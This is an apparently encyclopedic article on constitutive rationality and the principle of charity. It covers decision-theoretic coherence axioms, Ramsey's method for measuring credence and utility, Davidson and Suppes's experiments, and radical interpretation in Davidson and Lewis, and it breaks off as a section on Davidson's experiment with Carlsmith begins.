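# Constitutive Rationality and the Principle of Charity in Attributing Preferences

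## What are preferences, and what makes them coherent?

Constitutive rationality is the claim that some coherence is part of what it is to have beliefs and preferences. Its best-known defender, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003), held that an observer can attribute preferences to someone only as part of a set of attitudes that largely fit together, and that a creature whose attitudes did not fit together at all would have no preferences. If he was right, a test of whether preferences are coherent can never find wholesale incoherence. The claim draws on decision theory, which studies how beliefs, desires and choices cohere, and on the theory of interpretation, which studies how one person works out what another thinks and means.

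Suppose a café offers a woman two drinks on each of three mornings. She chooses tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over juice on Tuesday, and juice over tea on Wednesday. These choices are consistent with circular preferences, in which she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, but they don't establish them. She may have gone off tea by Wednesday, or mistaken one pot for another, or she may not care what she drinks and pick whatever is nearest. Each of these explanations credits her with attitudes that an observer has not seen, and the observer will probably choose among them by asking which makes the most sense of her.

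### Preference, choice, utility and credence

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that a preference is a subjective evaluation, because it belongs to a particular agent, and a comparative one. Liking tea is therefore a preference only when the agent likes it better than something else, such as coffee. An agent who considers two options equally good is indifferent between them.

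Choices are evidence of preferences, but in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. On his proposal, the woman's three choices simply are her preferences on those mornings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists now reject this proposal and take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices, although Samuelson's approach still has defenders in empirical economics. If preferences are judgements, a person can have a preference that doesn't show in her choices, or make a choice that misleads others about what she prefers.

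A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an option. The simplest utilities show only the order of the agent's preferences. A function u represents someone's preferences in this sense if u(a) > u(b) exactly when she prefers a to b. If a customer ranks tea over coffee over juice, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1.

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to capture the strength of preferences as well as their order. Suppose this customer's utility is 1 for tea and 0 for juice. To find her utility for coffee, we offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a ticket that gives tea with probability p and juice otherwise, and we vary p until she is indifferent. Coffee then has the same utility as the ticket's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied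 by its probability. If she is indifferent at p = 3/4, coffee has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, which puts it three quarters of the way from juice to tea. The end points 0 and 1 are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not.

Outside lotteries, nobody tells the agent the probabilities, so she has to rely on her own credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Preferences are also evidence of credences. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than the same prize on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey devised a method for measuring beliefs and desires that relies on observations of this sort.

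Theorists disagree about what such a method finds. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes the view that preferences define an agent's utilities from the view that they help an observer discover them. If utilities exist independently of preferences, an agent may have them and fail to act on them. If they are just a pattern in her preferences, it is less clear what utilities she has when the pattern breaks down.

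### The coherence axioms

Decision theorists place structural conditions, or axioms, on preferences. These conditions concern whether a person's preferences fit together, not whether something like tea is worth preferring. Three axioms matter most.

**Completeness** requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. A customer who can rank any two drinks on a menu has complete preferences over those drinks. The requirement is less plausible for weightier options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences mentions a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She need not be indifferent, because a small bonus on one side would decide the matter for an indifferent person but might not for her. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision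 theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without breaking any condition that rationality does impose.

**Transitivity** requires that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice. The clearest violation is a cyclic preference, which means preferring a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Choosing tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over juice on Tuesday and juice over tea on Wednesday doesn't prove that someone has a cyclic preference, because their tastes may have changed between Monday and Wednesday.

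But a cycle can arise without any change of taste. In George Schumm's example, an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison, the balls of the other two colours seem equally attractive to her.

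No utility function can represent such a cycle. If u represented it, then:

- u(a) > u(b), because she prefers a to b;
- u(b) > u(c), because she prefers b to c;
- u(c) > u(a), because she prefers c to a.

Suppose an agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. A utility function representing these preferences would require u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), so u(a) would have to be greater than itself. For a finite set of options, a utility function representing an agent's preferences exists if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive.

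**Independence** requires that if an agent prefers a to b, she also prefers a lottery that gives a with some probability and c otherwise to one that gives b with the same probability and c otherwise. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer "tea on heads, juice on tails" to "coffee on heads, juice on tails", because the two lotteries differ only in what they give on heads.

Many people violate this seemingly harmless axiom in a case that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives a version in which an organiser draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The prizes are as follows.

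| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and L3 to L4, because both are risky and L3 has the bigger prize. But the two lotteries in each pair have the same last column, and without that column L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4, so this combination of preferences violates independence. Preferring L2 to L1 implies, after subtracting 0.66 u($2,400) from both sides, that 0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0). Preferring L3 to L4 implies the reverse, so no choice of utilities satisfies both. Plenty of people with these preferences see nothing wrong with them, which makes independence more contentious than transitivity.

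Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies these three axioms, along with a technical one called continuity, can be described as maximising expected utility. Ten years later the statistician Leonard Savage gave axioms for cases where the agent isn't given probabilities, and his proof derives both her credences and her utilities from her preferences. Results like these are called representation theorems. They show that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. An agent can fit this description without calculating anything.

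### Description, norm and constitutive claim

"Preferences are transitive" can mean that people's preferences are in fact transitive, that they ought to be, or that transitivity is part of what makes something a preference. An argument about one of these claims often has no bearing on the others.

Read as a description, the sentence can be tested by asking people to choose between pairs of options and counting how often their choices form cycles. Buchak reports that theorists who aim to describe people's preferences have largely given up expected utility as a realistic account of actual agents, who consistently depart from it in predictable ways, and have proposed other models.

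If transitivity is a norm, violations don't refute it, just as wrong sums don't refute the rules of arithmetic. But defending the norm requires an argument that incoherent preferences are defective, and the usual one is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes. She enters a shop with A, and the dealer sells her C for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She leaves with the stamp she brought and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument depends on assumptions that critics dispute, such as that she will keep paying whatever happened in the earlier trades. Even if the argument works, it assumes that she has cyclic preferences and shows only that she would do better with others.

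The constitutive claim, that nothing incoherent enough would count as preferences, puts that assumption in question. Davidson argues for it by comparing preference with length, where transitivity seems to be part of what "longer than" means. Kirk Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, describes the position as treating the norms of reasoning and acting as descriptive requirements on being a thinker, so that a creature that didn't think and act largely as it ought wouldn't think or act at all.

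The constitutive claim must require only that a person's preferences be largely coherent. If any lapse meant that she had no preferences, nobody could have incoherent preferences, and coherence could not also serve as a standard for judging them. The claim must therefore allow local incoherence, which is a few violations within a mostly coherent pattern. It rules out only wholesale incoherence, in which violations are so widespread that no pattern is left.

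The claims are not wholly independent. If the constitutive claim is true and people have preferences, then their preferences must be coherent to some degree, and no experiment is needed to establish this. The norm does not imply that people's preferences are coherent, since one can think that everybody ought to have transitive preferences and that hardly anybody does.

### Charity in translation and interpretation

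The constitutive claim comes partly from a thought experiment about translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator trying to understand a wholly unknown language. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the case, she can rely only on the speakers' behaviour and what happens around them.

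Quine's translator can start from which sentences speakers accept and which they reject. If adding a word to any short sentence they accept yields one they reject, and vice versa, the word means "not". If a word joins two short sentences into a compound that they accept just when they accept both parts, it means "and". Suppose a traveller reports that these speakers accept sentences of the form "p and not p". By the test for "and", they must accept both p and "not p", but by the test for "not", anyone who accepts p rejects "not p". The report cannot be right, and the traveller has most likely mistranslated "and" or "not". Quine noticed that we interpret speakers of our own language in the same way. When a neighbour answers a question with "yes and no", we assume he is taking the question in two senses rather than affirming and denying the same thing.

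Quine drew from such cases the general maxim that assertions that look startlingly false probably come from a hidden difference of language. He connected it with a rule that the philosopher Neil Wilson had called the principle of charity, and the name stuck. In its broad form, the principle is that an interpreter should find others largely rational and right.

Davidson, who had been Quine's student, widened the task to radical interpretation, which means working out what an agent believes, wants and means without knowing any of it beforehand. Suppose a man looks out of the window and utters a sentence that he evidently holds true. He may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is snowing and be wrong. An interpreter could work out his meaning from his beliefs, or the reverse, but she begins with neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas (2017) explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald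 Davidson* that charity solves this problem by holding belief constant. The interpreter assumes that the man is mostly right about his surroundings, sees that it is raining, and infers that this is what his sentence means.

Davidson later divided the principle into correspondence, the assumption that a speaker's beliefs are largely true, and coherence, the assumption that his attitudes are largely rational. Preferences come under coherence, because Davidson applied charity to every attitude with a content, not just to belief. He wrote, "We make sense of particular beliefs only as they cohere with other beliefs", and then added preferences, intentions, hopes and fears to the list (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*). In the café, for example, an observer who reads Monday's choice as a preference for tea has to suppose that the woman believed there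 was tea in the pot she pointed to, and that she wanted to drink it.

### Charity as a method and charity as constitutive

One can follow the principle of charity for two different reasons. Methodological rationality is the claim that coherence is a useful starting assumption, which evidence may overturn. Much of what Quine wrote fits this reading. He defended the maxim by arguing that, beyond a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than silliness in the other person. That is a judgement of probability, so it could be false of a particular person. His treatment of "and" and "not" is stricter, because his tests for those words rule out an openly accepted contradiction.

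Davidson took charity to be constitutive throughout. Amoretti and colleagues report that he regarded it as "not an option" but a part of interpretation itself, and Ludwig traces the coherence half to reflection on what an agent is, rather than to observation of how agents behave. Many readers connect this with interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. If having attitudes consists in being interpretable, and interpretation requires coherence, then having attitudes requires coherence, as constitutive rationality claims. But one could accept constitutive rationality without interpretationism, by holding that coherence belongs to the nature of belief and preference because of the part these states play in producing action, whether or not anyone could interpret them.

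In ordinary cases the two kinds of charity lead interpreters to do the same thing. Faced with the three mornings at the café, either interpreter would first look for a change of taste or a mistaken pot. Either could end up accepting that the woman's preferences among drinks are circular, provided that the rest of her attitudes made sense. The two interpreters differ only if the disorder spreads to everything she does and no reinterpretation removes it. The methodological interpreter may then conclude that her preferences are thoroughly incoherent. On Davidson's view, an interpreter cannot draw that conclusion, because without finding a coherent pattern the interpreter has no grounds for attributing any preferences to her.

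## How can beliefs and desires be worked out from choices?

A choice depends on both what the chooser believes and what she wants, but an observer sees only the choice. Suppose a woman chooses a ticket over $2, where the ticket pays $10 if a certain horse wins and nothing if it loses. She may think the horse will probably win, or she may doubt it but care so little about $2 that even a slim chance of $10 seems better. If we set her utility at 0 for nothing and 1 for $10, the ticket's expected utility equals her credence that the horse will win. Her choice shows only that this credence is at least as high as her utility for $2. A credence of 0.6 and a utility of 0.5 would explain it, and so would a credence of 0.2 and a utility of 0.1.

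An observer could work out a person's utilities from her choices if he knew her credences, or her credences if he knew her utilities. *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* (Lee 2010) describes how Davidson met the problem of knowing neither in the 1950s, when he ran experiments on decision-making with the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Radical interpretation poses the same problem, with belief and meaning in place of belief and desire. Engineers also face it when they want a machine to infer people's wishes from their behaviour.

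### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey solved the problem in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931. His solution begins with a choice in which the utilities cancel out.

The observer looks for an event E that the woman considers exactly as likely as not. He offers her two tickets. One pays $10 if E occurs and nothing otherwise, and the other pays nothing if E occurs and $10 otherwise. If she prefers one of them, she presumably thinks it the likelier to pay, so he tries a different event. If she is indifferent, and would rather have $10 than nothing, her credence in E must be 0.5. Writing c for that credence, her indifference means that

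c × u($10) + (1 − c) × u($0) = c × u($0) + (1 − c) × u($10).

Whenever u($10) and u($0) differ, this holds only if c = 1 − c. The observer doesn't need to know either utility.

He can now use E to measure utilities. He sets u($0) = 0 and u($10) = 1, and looks for a sum that she values as much as the ticket that pays $10 if E. Suppose the sum is $4. The ticket's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so u($4) = 0.5. Next he offers her a ticket that pays $4 if E and nothing otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she is indifferent between this ticket and $2 for certain, then u($2) = 0.25.

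He can use these utilities to measure her credence in another event, F, such as the horse's winning. Suppose she is indifferent between $2 for certain and a ticket that pays $10 if F and nothing otherwise. The ticket's expected utility is her credence in F multiplied by 1, the utility of $10. Because she is indifferent, this equals the utility of $2, which is 0.25, so her credence in F is 0.25.

At every step, the observer assumes that her attitudes fit together in some way.

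| She is indifferent between | He infers | He assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| $10 if E, and $10 if not E | Credence in E = 0.5 | her credences in E and not-E add up to 1, and $10 is worth the same to her whether or not E occurs |
| $4, and $10 if E | u($4) = 0.5 | she weighs each prize by its probability, which requires independence |
| $2, and $4 if E | u($2) = 0.25 | $4 is worth as much to her as it was in the previous choice, and her preferences are transitive |
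| $2, and $10 if F | Credence in F = 0.25 | the utilities that he measured with E still apply when the prizes depend on F |

He also needs completeness throughout. If she can't compare $4 with a ticket, he has no way to give $4 a number.

Transitivity matters because each sum must have a single utility. Suppose she is indifferent between $7 for certain and a ticket that pays $10 if E and $4 otherwise, so that u($7) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A ticket that pays $7 if E and $2 otherwise then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as $4 for certain and as a ticket that pays $10 if E and nothing otherwise. The observer can predict, before he makes the offer, that she will be indifferent among these three. If she is indifferent between $4 and each of the two tickets but prefers one ticket to the other, no single utility for $4 fits all her choices.

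Independence allows the observer to assume that a prize adds the same amount to a ticket's value whatever the ticket pays in other cases. People with the preferences that Allais described, who give up money for certainty, violate this assumption. Such a person might accept $3 for certain in place of a ticket that pays $10 if E. The observer would then conclude that u($3) = 0.5, mistaking her liking for certainty for part of the value she places on $3.

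Her credences also have to cohere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, Ramsey's definition of credence presupposes that a person's credences in an event and in its not occurring add up to 1. Since the woman's credence in F is 0.25, she should be indifferent between $7 and a ticket that pays $10 if F does not occur. If she instead values that ticket at only $4, the method gives her a credence of 0.5 that F will not occur, so her two credences add up to 0.75. Her credences may be incoherent, her tastes may have changed between the choices, or the observer may have made a mistake. He can't tell which from these choices alone.

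Ramsey also required E to be ethically neutral, which means roughly that the agent doesn't care whether E occurs except for the prizes. If E were her own bankruptcy, $10 might matter far more to her if E occurred than if it didn't, and the utilities would no longer cancel. Philosophers have often questioned this notion, and Edward Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a representation theorem that doesn't need it. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his psychological reading of credence and instead took it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

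### The Stanford experiments

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes the probabilities in a lottery as given. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, objected that it doesn't explain what these probabilities mean in terms of behaviour. Lee reports that they did not want to assume that events have objective probabilities, or that people know them. They turned to Ramsey's method because it derives credences and utilities from choices alone.

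In 1954 Davidson and Suppes tested a version of the method with the psychologist Sidney Siegel. They wanted to measure the utility of money, as Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had done in 1948–49. Once they found an event E that a participant treated as an even chance, they could compare one gamble with another. Suppose the woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $10 if E and nothing otherwise, and a ticket that pays $7 if E and $2 otherwise. Since she treats E as an even chance, u($10) + u($0) = u($7) + u($2). Going from $7 to $10 is therefore worth as much to her as going from nothing to $2. Neither ticket offers a sure thing, so a liking for certainty can't distort the result. A later Stanford experiment used a die with nonsense syllables on its sides instead of numbers, presumably so that nobody would bet on a favourite number.

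Moscati (2016), in a history of the two experiments, says that both groups thought their findings supported expected utility theory and showed that utility is measurable. The Stanford group of Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, interpreted their results as holding only for some individuals and in appropriate conditions. Davidson and Suppes (1956) later extended the method in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, measuring utilities for things other than money and using them to predict further choices. Suppes and Walsh, in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, returned to small sums of money with a model designed to avoid a criticism of the earlier one.

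How much these results show about coherence depends on how the experimenters recognised indifference. According to Lee, they took a participant's choosing an option as a sign that she weakly preferred it, and counted her as indifferent between two options if she weakly preferred each to the other. Someone who picks the left-hand ticket at ten o'clock and the right-hand one at eleven therefore counts as indifferent, although she might have changed her mind or have inconsistent preferences. This definition makes participants look more coherent than an observer could otherwise be sure they are. Such switches were common enough to need their own theory. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) starts from the observation that people don't always choose the same way when they face the same options, even in circumstances that seem alike in every relevant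 respect.

*Decision Making* (1957), the book that Davidson, Suppes and Siegel wrote about their experiments, takes the approach of methodological rationality. Davidson did not yet hold that preferences must be coherent, and the book treats stable and transitive preferences as simplifying assumptions that a participant's decisions could refute. If the predictions failed, the experimenters would have to revise the formal model or their way of connecting it with behaviour. The book even suggests a theory of utility for people who find some options incomparable, and whose preferences are therefore incomplete. But it notes that testing whether someone's preferences are transitive takes time, and that the test means little unless those preferences stay the same throughout.

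### Preferences between uninterpreted sentences

After another experiment, with Merrill Carlsmith, Davidson left experimental psychology for philosophy, where Ramsey's method was no longer enough for him. To offer someone a ticket that pays $10 if a horse wins, an experimenter has to describe it in words she understands. A radical interpreter doesn't know her language, so he can't start from her preferences between gambles. Rabinowicz explains in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* that Davidson needed evidence about preferences that an interpreter could collect before knowing what any sentence meant.

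From 1978 he looked for it in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker had proved a representation theorem. Jeffrey's agents have preferences between propositions, as someone might prefer one piece of news to another. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Karla has a utility of 1 for a picnic in sunshine and 0 for a picnic in rain. If her utility for a picnic is 0.8, she must think sunshine four times as likely as rain, given that there is a picnic. Her preferences are evidence of her credences even if nobody has offered her a bet.

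The axioms of this theory require only that the agent can combine the objects of her preferences by "and", "or" and "not". Davidson therefore replaced propositions with sentences of Karla's own language. His interpreter starts with evidence about which of two sentences she would rather have true, and proceeds in three stages:

1. He finds the words in her language that work like "and", "or" and "not".
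2. He uses the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem to find her credence and utility for each sentence.
3. He compares her credences with what is happening around her, and uses the principle of charity to work out what the sentences mean.

Karla's credences help us work out what her sentences mean because they show what she treats as evidence for what. In Davidson's example, if one sentence means that there is a patter on the roof and another means that it is raining, then accepting the first should raise her credence in the second.

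It isn't obvious how the interpreter could observe Karla's preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, ask how he could tell whether she picks a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she believes it already is.

Davidson took three attempts to identify the connectives. In 1978 he tried to identify "neither … nor" by a rule that holds only for sentences whose truth Karla considers probabilistically independent, but he had no test for independence. In 1979 he tried "either … or, but not both", and assumed that the truth of exactly one of two sentences must rank between the two sentences in preference. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger showed him that this was wrong. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 2 and 3. Let A be true in the outcomes worth 0 and 2, and B in those worth 0 and 3. A has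 a utility of 1 and B has a utility of 1.5. Exactly one of them is true in the outcomes worth 2 and 3, so the truth of exactly one has a utility of 2.5, which is higher than that of either sentence.

Davidson finally chose the Sheffer stroke, the connective that means "not both". Logicians can define all the other truth-functional connectives with it. For example, "not both p and p" means "not p". Davidson identified the stroke using the fact that a tautology, such as "either it will rain or it won't", is no news. The tautology's utility is an average of the utilities of p and not-p, so if p is better than no news, not-p can't be.

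Let the symbol ↑ stand for a word in Karla's language that might mean "not both". If it does, p ↑ p means "not p" and q ↑ (q ↑ q) is a tautology. Karla must then never prefer both p and p ↑ p to the supposed tautology, or the supposed tautology to both. Davidson later added that she must prefer some sentences of the form p ↑ p to others.

Rabinowicz found that other connectives pass this test. If ↑ means "neither … nor", q ↑ (q ↑ q) is a contradiction. Contradictions have no utility in Jeffrey's theory, so Karla can't rank anything against this one and can't violate the rule. Rabinowicz rules this case out by requiring her to rank at least one sentence against the supposed tautology. But ↑ might still mean something like "it is impossible that both", which is not truth-functional. He suggests that the interpreter should tentatively assume that ↑ is the Sheffer stroke, and keep that assumption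 if the rest of Karla's preferences then satisfy the axioms. This seems a fair defence of Davidson, who always held that an interpretation has to be judged as a whole.

Rabinowicz thinks another objection is more serious. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem requires a set of propositions that can always be made more specific. The set must also contain, for any collection of its propositions, however large, a proposition exactly as strong as all of them together. A language has at most as many sentences as there are whole numbers, and no set of that size meets both requirements. Replacing propositions with sentences lets the interpreter start without knowing what the sentences mean, but it also prevents him from using the theorem. Davidson was willing to accept some indeterminacy, so an approximate version of the theorem might be enough for him, but someone would have to prove it. Rabinowicz says that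 Davidson never discussed the problem.

### Lewis on radical interpretation

The American philosopher David Lewis discussed the same problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). His interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to find out what Karl believes and desires. Lewis proposed two main principles, the first of which is the Rationalisation Principle. It says that the interpreter should credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, for example, his beliefs and desires should make raising it a good idea. The second is Lewis's version of the Principle of Charity, which says that the interpreter should take Karl to believe what he ought to believe, given his evidence, and to desire what he ought to desire.

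Many readers take Lewis to hold that Karl's beliefs and desires are simply those that would make his behaviour as rational as possible. Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that this reading is mistaken, though he admits that Lewis's 1974 paper encourages it. Lewis later called the paper "too behaviouristic".

On Elliott's reading, Lewis starts from folk psychology, people's largely tacit understanding of how beliefs, desires, evidence and behaviour affect one another. Beliefs and desires are inner states that, in human beings generally, typically play the roles folk psychology describes. Karl might therefore believe himself a fool and desire fame even if the best interpretation of his own behaviour included neither attitude, because he would only have to be in the inner states that play those roles in other people.

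Elliott also rejects the idea that the interpreter weighs evidence and behaviour separately and then finds a compromise. The interpretation also depends on what Karl would do if his evidence were different. He may be afraid of clowns even if no circus ever comes to town, because he is in a state that would make him run from anyone with a red nose and silly shoes. Elliott calls such facts evidence-counterfactual dispositions. Lewis used them in his principles of fit, which connect the content of a state with its causes and effects. Because several interpretations may fit equally well, he added principles of humanity, which favour some contents over others. For example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, so an interpreter should look for something else for Karl to want.

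Lewis's theory is a modest form of constitutive rationality. He thought that in folk psychology we credit people with "a modicum of rationality" and expect them to make mistakes. An interpreter who explained away all Karl's mistakes would therefore interpret him badly.

### Underdetermined, inapplicable or inaccessible

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that decision theory can't do what they take Davidson and Lewis to need from it. They assume there is a fact about what Karla believes, and ask whether a radical interpreter could discover it using a representation theorem. The interpreter needs axioms weak enough for ordinary people to satisfy, since otherwise those people would have no beliefs or desires. The axioms must also be strong enough to settle what Karla believes. In their view, every existing theorem faces at least one of three problems, which form a trilemma.

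**Underdetermination** is the problem with Jeffrey's theory. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider two propositions:

- X: Karla's career will go well, and London will get snow in December 2020.
- Y: her career will go well, and Copenhagen will get snow that month.

Karla may well think one of these more likely than the other. But even if her preferences satisfy all of Jeffrey's axioms, they determine only the product of each proposition's credence and utility, so a higher credence can make up for a lower utility. Suppose she lives in London and loves snow, so she would be happier about X than about Y. If we set the utility of a tautology at 0, the following interpretations fit her preferences equally well.

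| Interpretation | Credence in X | Utility of X | Credence in Y | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 0.24 | 1 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Credence times utility is 0.40 for X and 0.24 for Y under both interpretations. To get B from A, we multiply each proposition's credence by 1 + u/2, where u is its utility under A, and divide its utility by the same number. This never changes which of two propositions she prefers, as long as every proposition's utility under A is above −2. But she thinks Y is more likely than X under A, and X is more likely than Y under B.

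Hattiangadi and Stefánsson claim that such a reversal is possible for almost any two logically independent propositions. This seems too strong, because if Karla valued X and Y equally, any permissible rescaling would multiply both credences by the same number. The problem is still serious for Davidson. If Karla accepts a sentence when her credence in it passes some threshold, then A and B may disagree about which sentences she accepts. The interpreter needs to know which sentences these are in order to make them largely true, as Davidson's principle of charity requires.

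**Inapplicability** arises when a theorem avoids this problem with stronger axioms. Savage's theorem gives each agent a single set of credences, but requires her to have preferences between acts that could not exist. It assumes that, for any consequence, some act produces it whatever happens. Suppose Karla thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everyone. She would need a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have reduced the requirement to two such acts, but even two are implausible. If satisfying Savage's axioms were part of what it is to have beliefs, nobody could believe anything without having preferences about impossible acts.

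Jeffrey's theory has its own remedy, which is to assume that for anything Karla considers, there is something she would like even better. Her preferences then determine the order of her credences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are like this, and it would be strange if someone had no beliefs just because their desires had a limit.

**Inaccessibility** means that a theorem depends on facts that the interpreter couldn't discover from the physical facts. James Joyce adds to Jeffrey's theory a relation of being more confident in one proposition than in another, which he doesn't derive from preferences. This gives Karla a single set of credences, but only if the interpreter already knows which propositions she is more confident in. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Karla might prefer learning "if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white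 wine" to learning "if there is beef, there will be beer". An observer can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice between meals would show which conditional she prefers. Davidson's interpreter could offer her the sentences themselves, but the test for the Sheffer stroke wouldn't help him find her word for "if", because Bradley's conditional is not truth-functional.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report a more general objection from Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg. A representation theorem proves that an observer can describe an agent as having certain credences and utilities, but not that she has them. In the table above, for example, an observer can describe Karla as having a credence of 0.20 or 0.40 in X, but they can't both be her credence. To conclude that an agent has the attitudes described, one needs a further premise, such as interpretationism. This premise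 doesn't follow from the theorem, so interpretationists have to argue for it on other grounds.

### Interpretationist replies

Davidson would probably have replied that some indeterminacy does no harm. He compared different interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperatures. The comparison works when two interpretations differ only in their units. But changing from Fahrenheit to Centigrade never changes which of two days was warmer, whereas A and B differ on which proposition Karla thinks is more likely. Davidson could say that there is no fact about which one she thinks is more likely, but this is hard to accept if she can tell us without hesitation.

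A better reply is that the interpreter can use more evidence than her preferences. Rabinowicz reports Isaac Levi's suggestion that Davidson's interpreter could use his own beliefs and values, together with the principle of charity, to rule out some of the interpretations that fit her preferences. Rabinowicz doubts that this is possible so early, when the interpreter doesn't yet know what any of her sentences mean. But he allows that the interpreter could revise his first guesses if they later made charity hard to apply.

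Elliott defends Lewis along similar lines. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson take Lewis to argue that Karl's choices determine his preferences, and that a representation theorem then determines his beliefs and desires. Elliott replies that Lewis never claimed that preferences alone are enough, and repeatedly stressed evidence and reasonableness. If Karla has read for years that it snows more often in Copenhagen than in London, anyone who adopts interpretation B has to explain why she thinks X is more likely than Y. An interpretation that fits her preferences equally well and makes better sense of her evidence would be better.

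Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipated an appeal to evidence. They argue that to know what Karla ought to conclude from her evidence, the interpreter must know how she understood it and what she believed beforehand, which is part of what he is trying to find out. Elliott replies that the interpreter doesn't have to find out any of this first. He can look for the experiences, beliefs, desires and options that fit together best, as one solves simultaneous equations. This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't guarantee a single solution. Lewis conjectured that only one interpretation could satisfy his principles perfectly, but he gave no proof and never stated the principles in full.

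Elliott has a stronger case against inapplicability. He distinguishes what a decision theory requires of an agent from the extra assumptions needed to prove that the agent's credences are unique. Preferences can fit Jeffrey's theory without satisfying every axiom of the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, and it is the theorem, not the theory, that requires uncountably many propositions. If this is right, neither Savage's impossible acts nor the limits of human language show that ordinary people lack beliefs and desires. The distinction helps Davidson less, because he wanted to use the theorem itself to find credences.

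Elliott also doubts that an observer can read preferences directly from choices. Karl is cycling along a path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the same lane. He would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather continue and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. To test the second preference, an observer might take away the option of changing lanes. But Karl has to learn that he can't change lanes, and he may infer that the other cyclist can't either. He would then stop, although he previously preferred to continue. Ramsey's method faces the same difficulty, since a stranger's offer of a bet on a horse may change someone's opinion of the horse. An observer who overlooked such changes in belief could mistake a coherent person for an incoherent one.

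## Why did Davidson think we cannot make sense of a cyclic preference?

In his last experiment as a psychologist, run with Merrill Carlsmith, Davidson saw people's choices become coherent without any teaching or reward. He later used the experiment to argue that an observer could never have good grounds for attributing a cyclic preference to anyone.

### The experiment with Carlsmith

In the experiment Davidson (2001) describes in *Essays on Actions and Events*, each participant chose one option from every possible pair in a small set, then repeated the task in several later sessions. The options were complicated enough to hide the repetition, so participants couldn't remember their earlier choices. They received their winnings only at the end, so they couldn't learn from the results. The experimenters checked the choices from each session for cycles.

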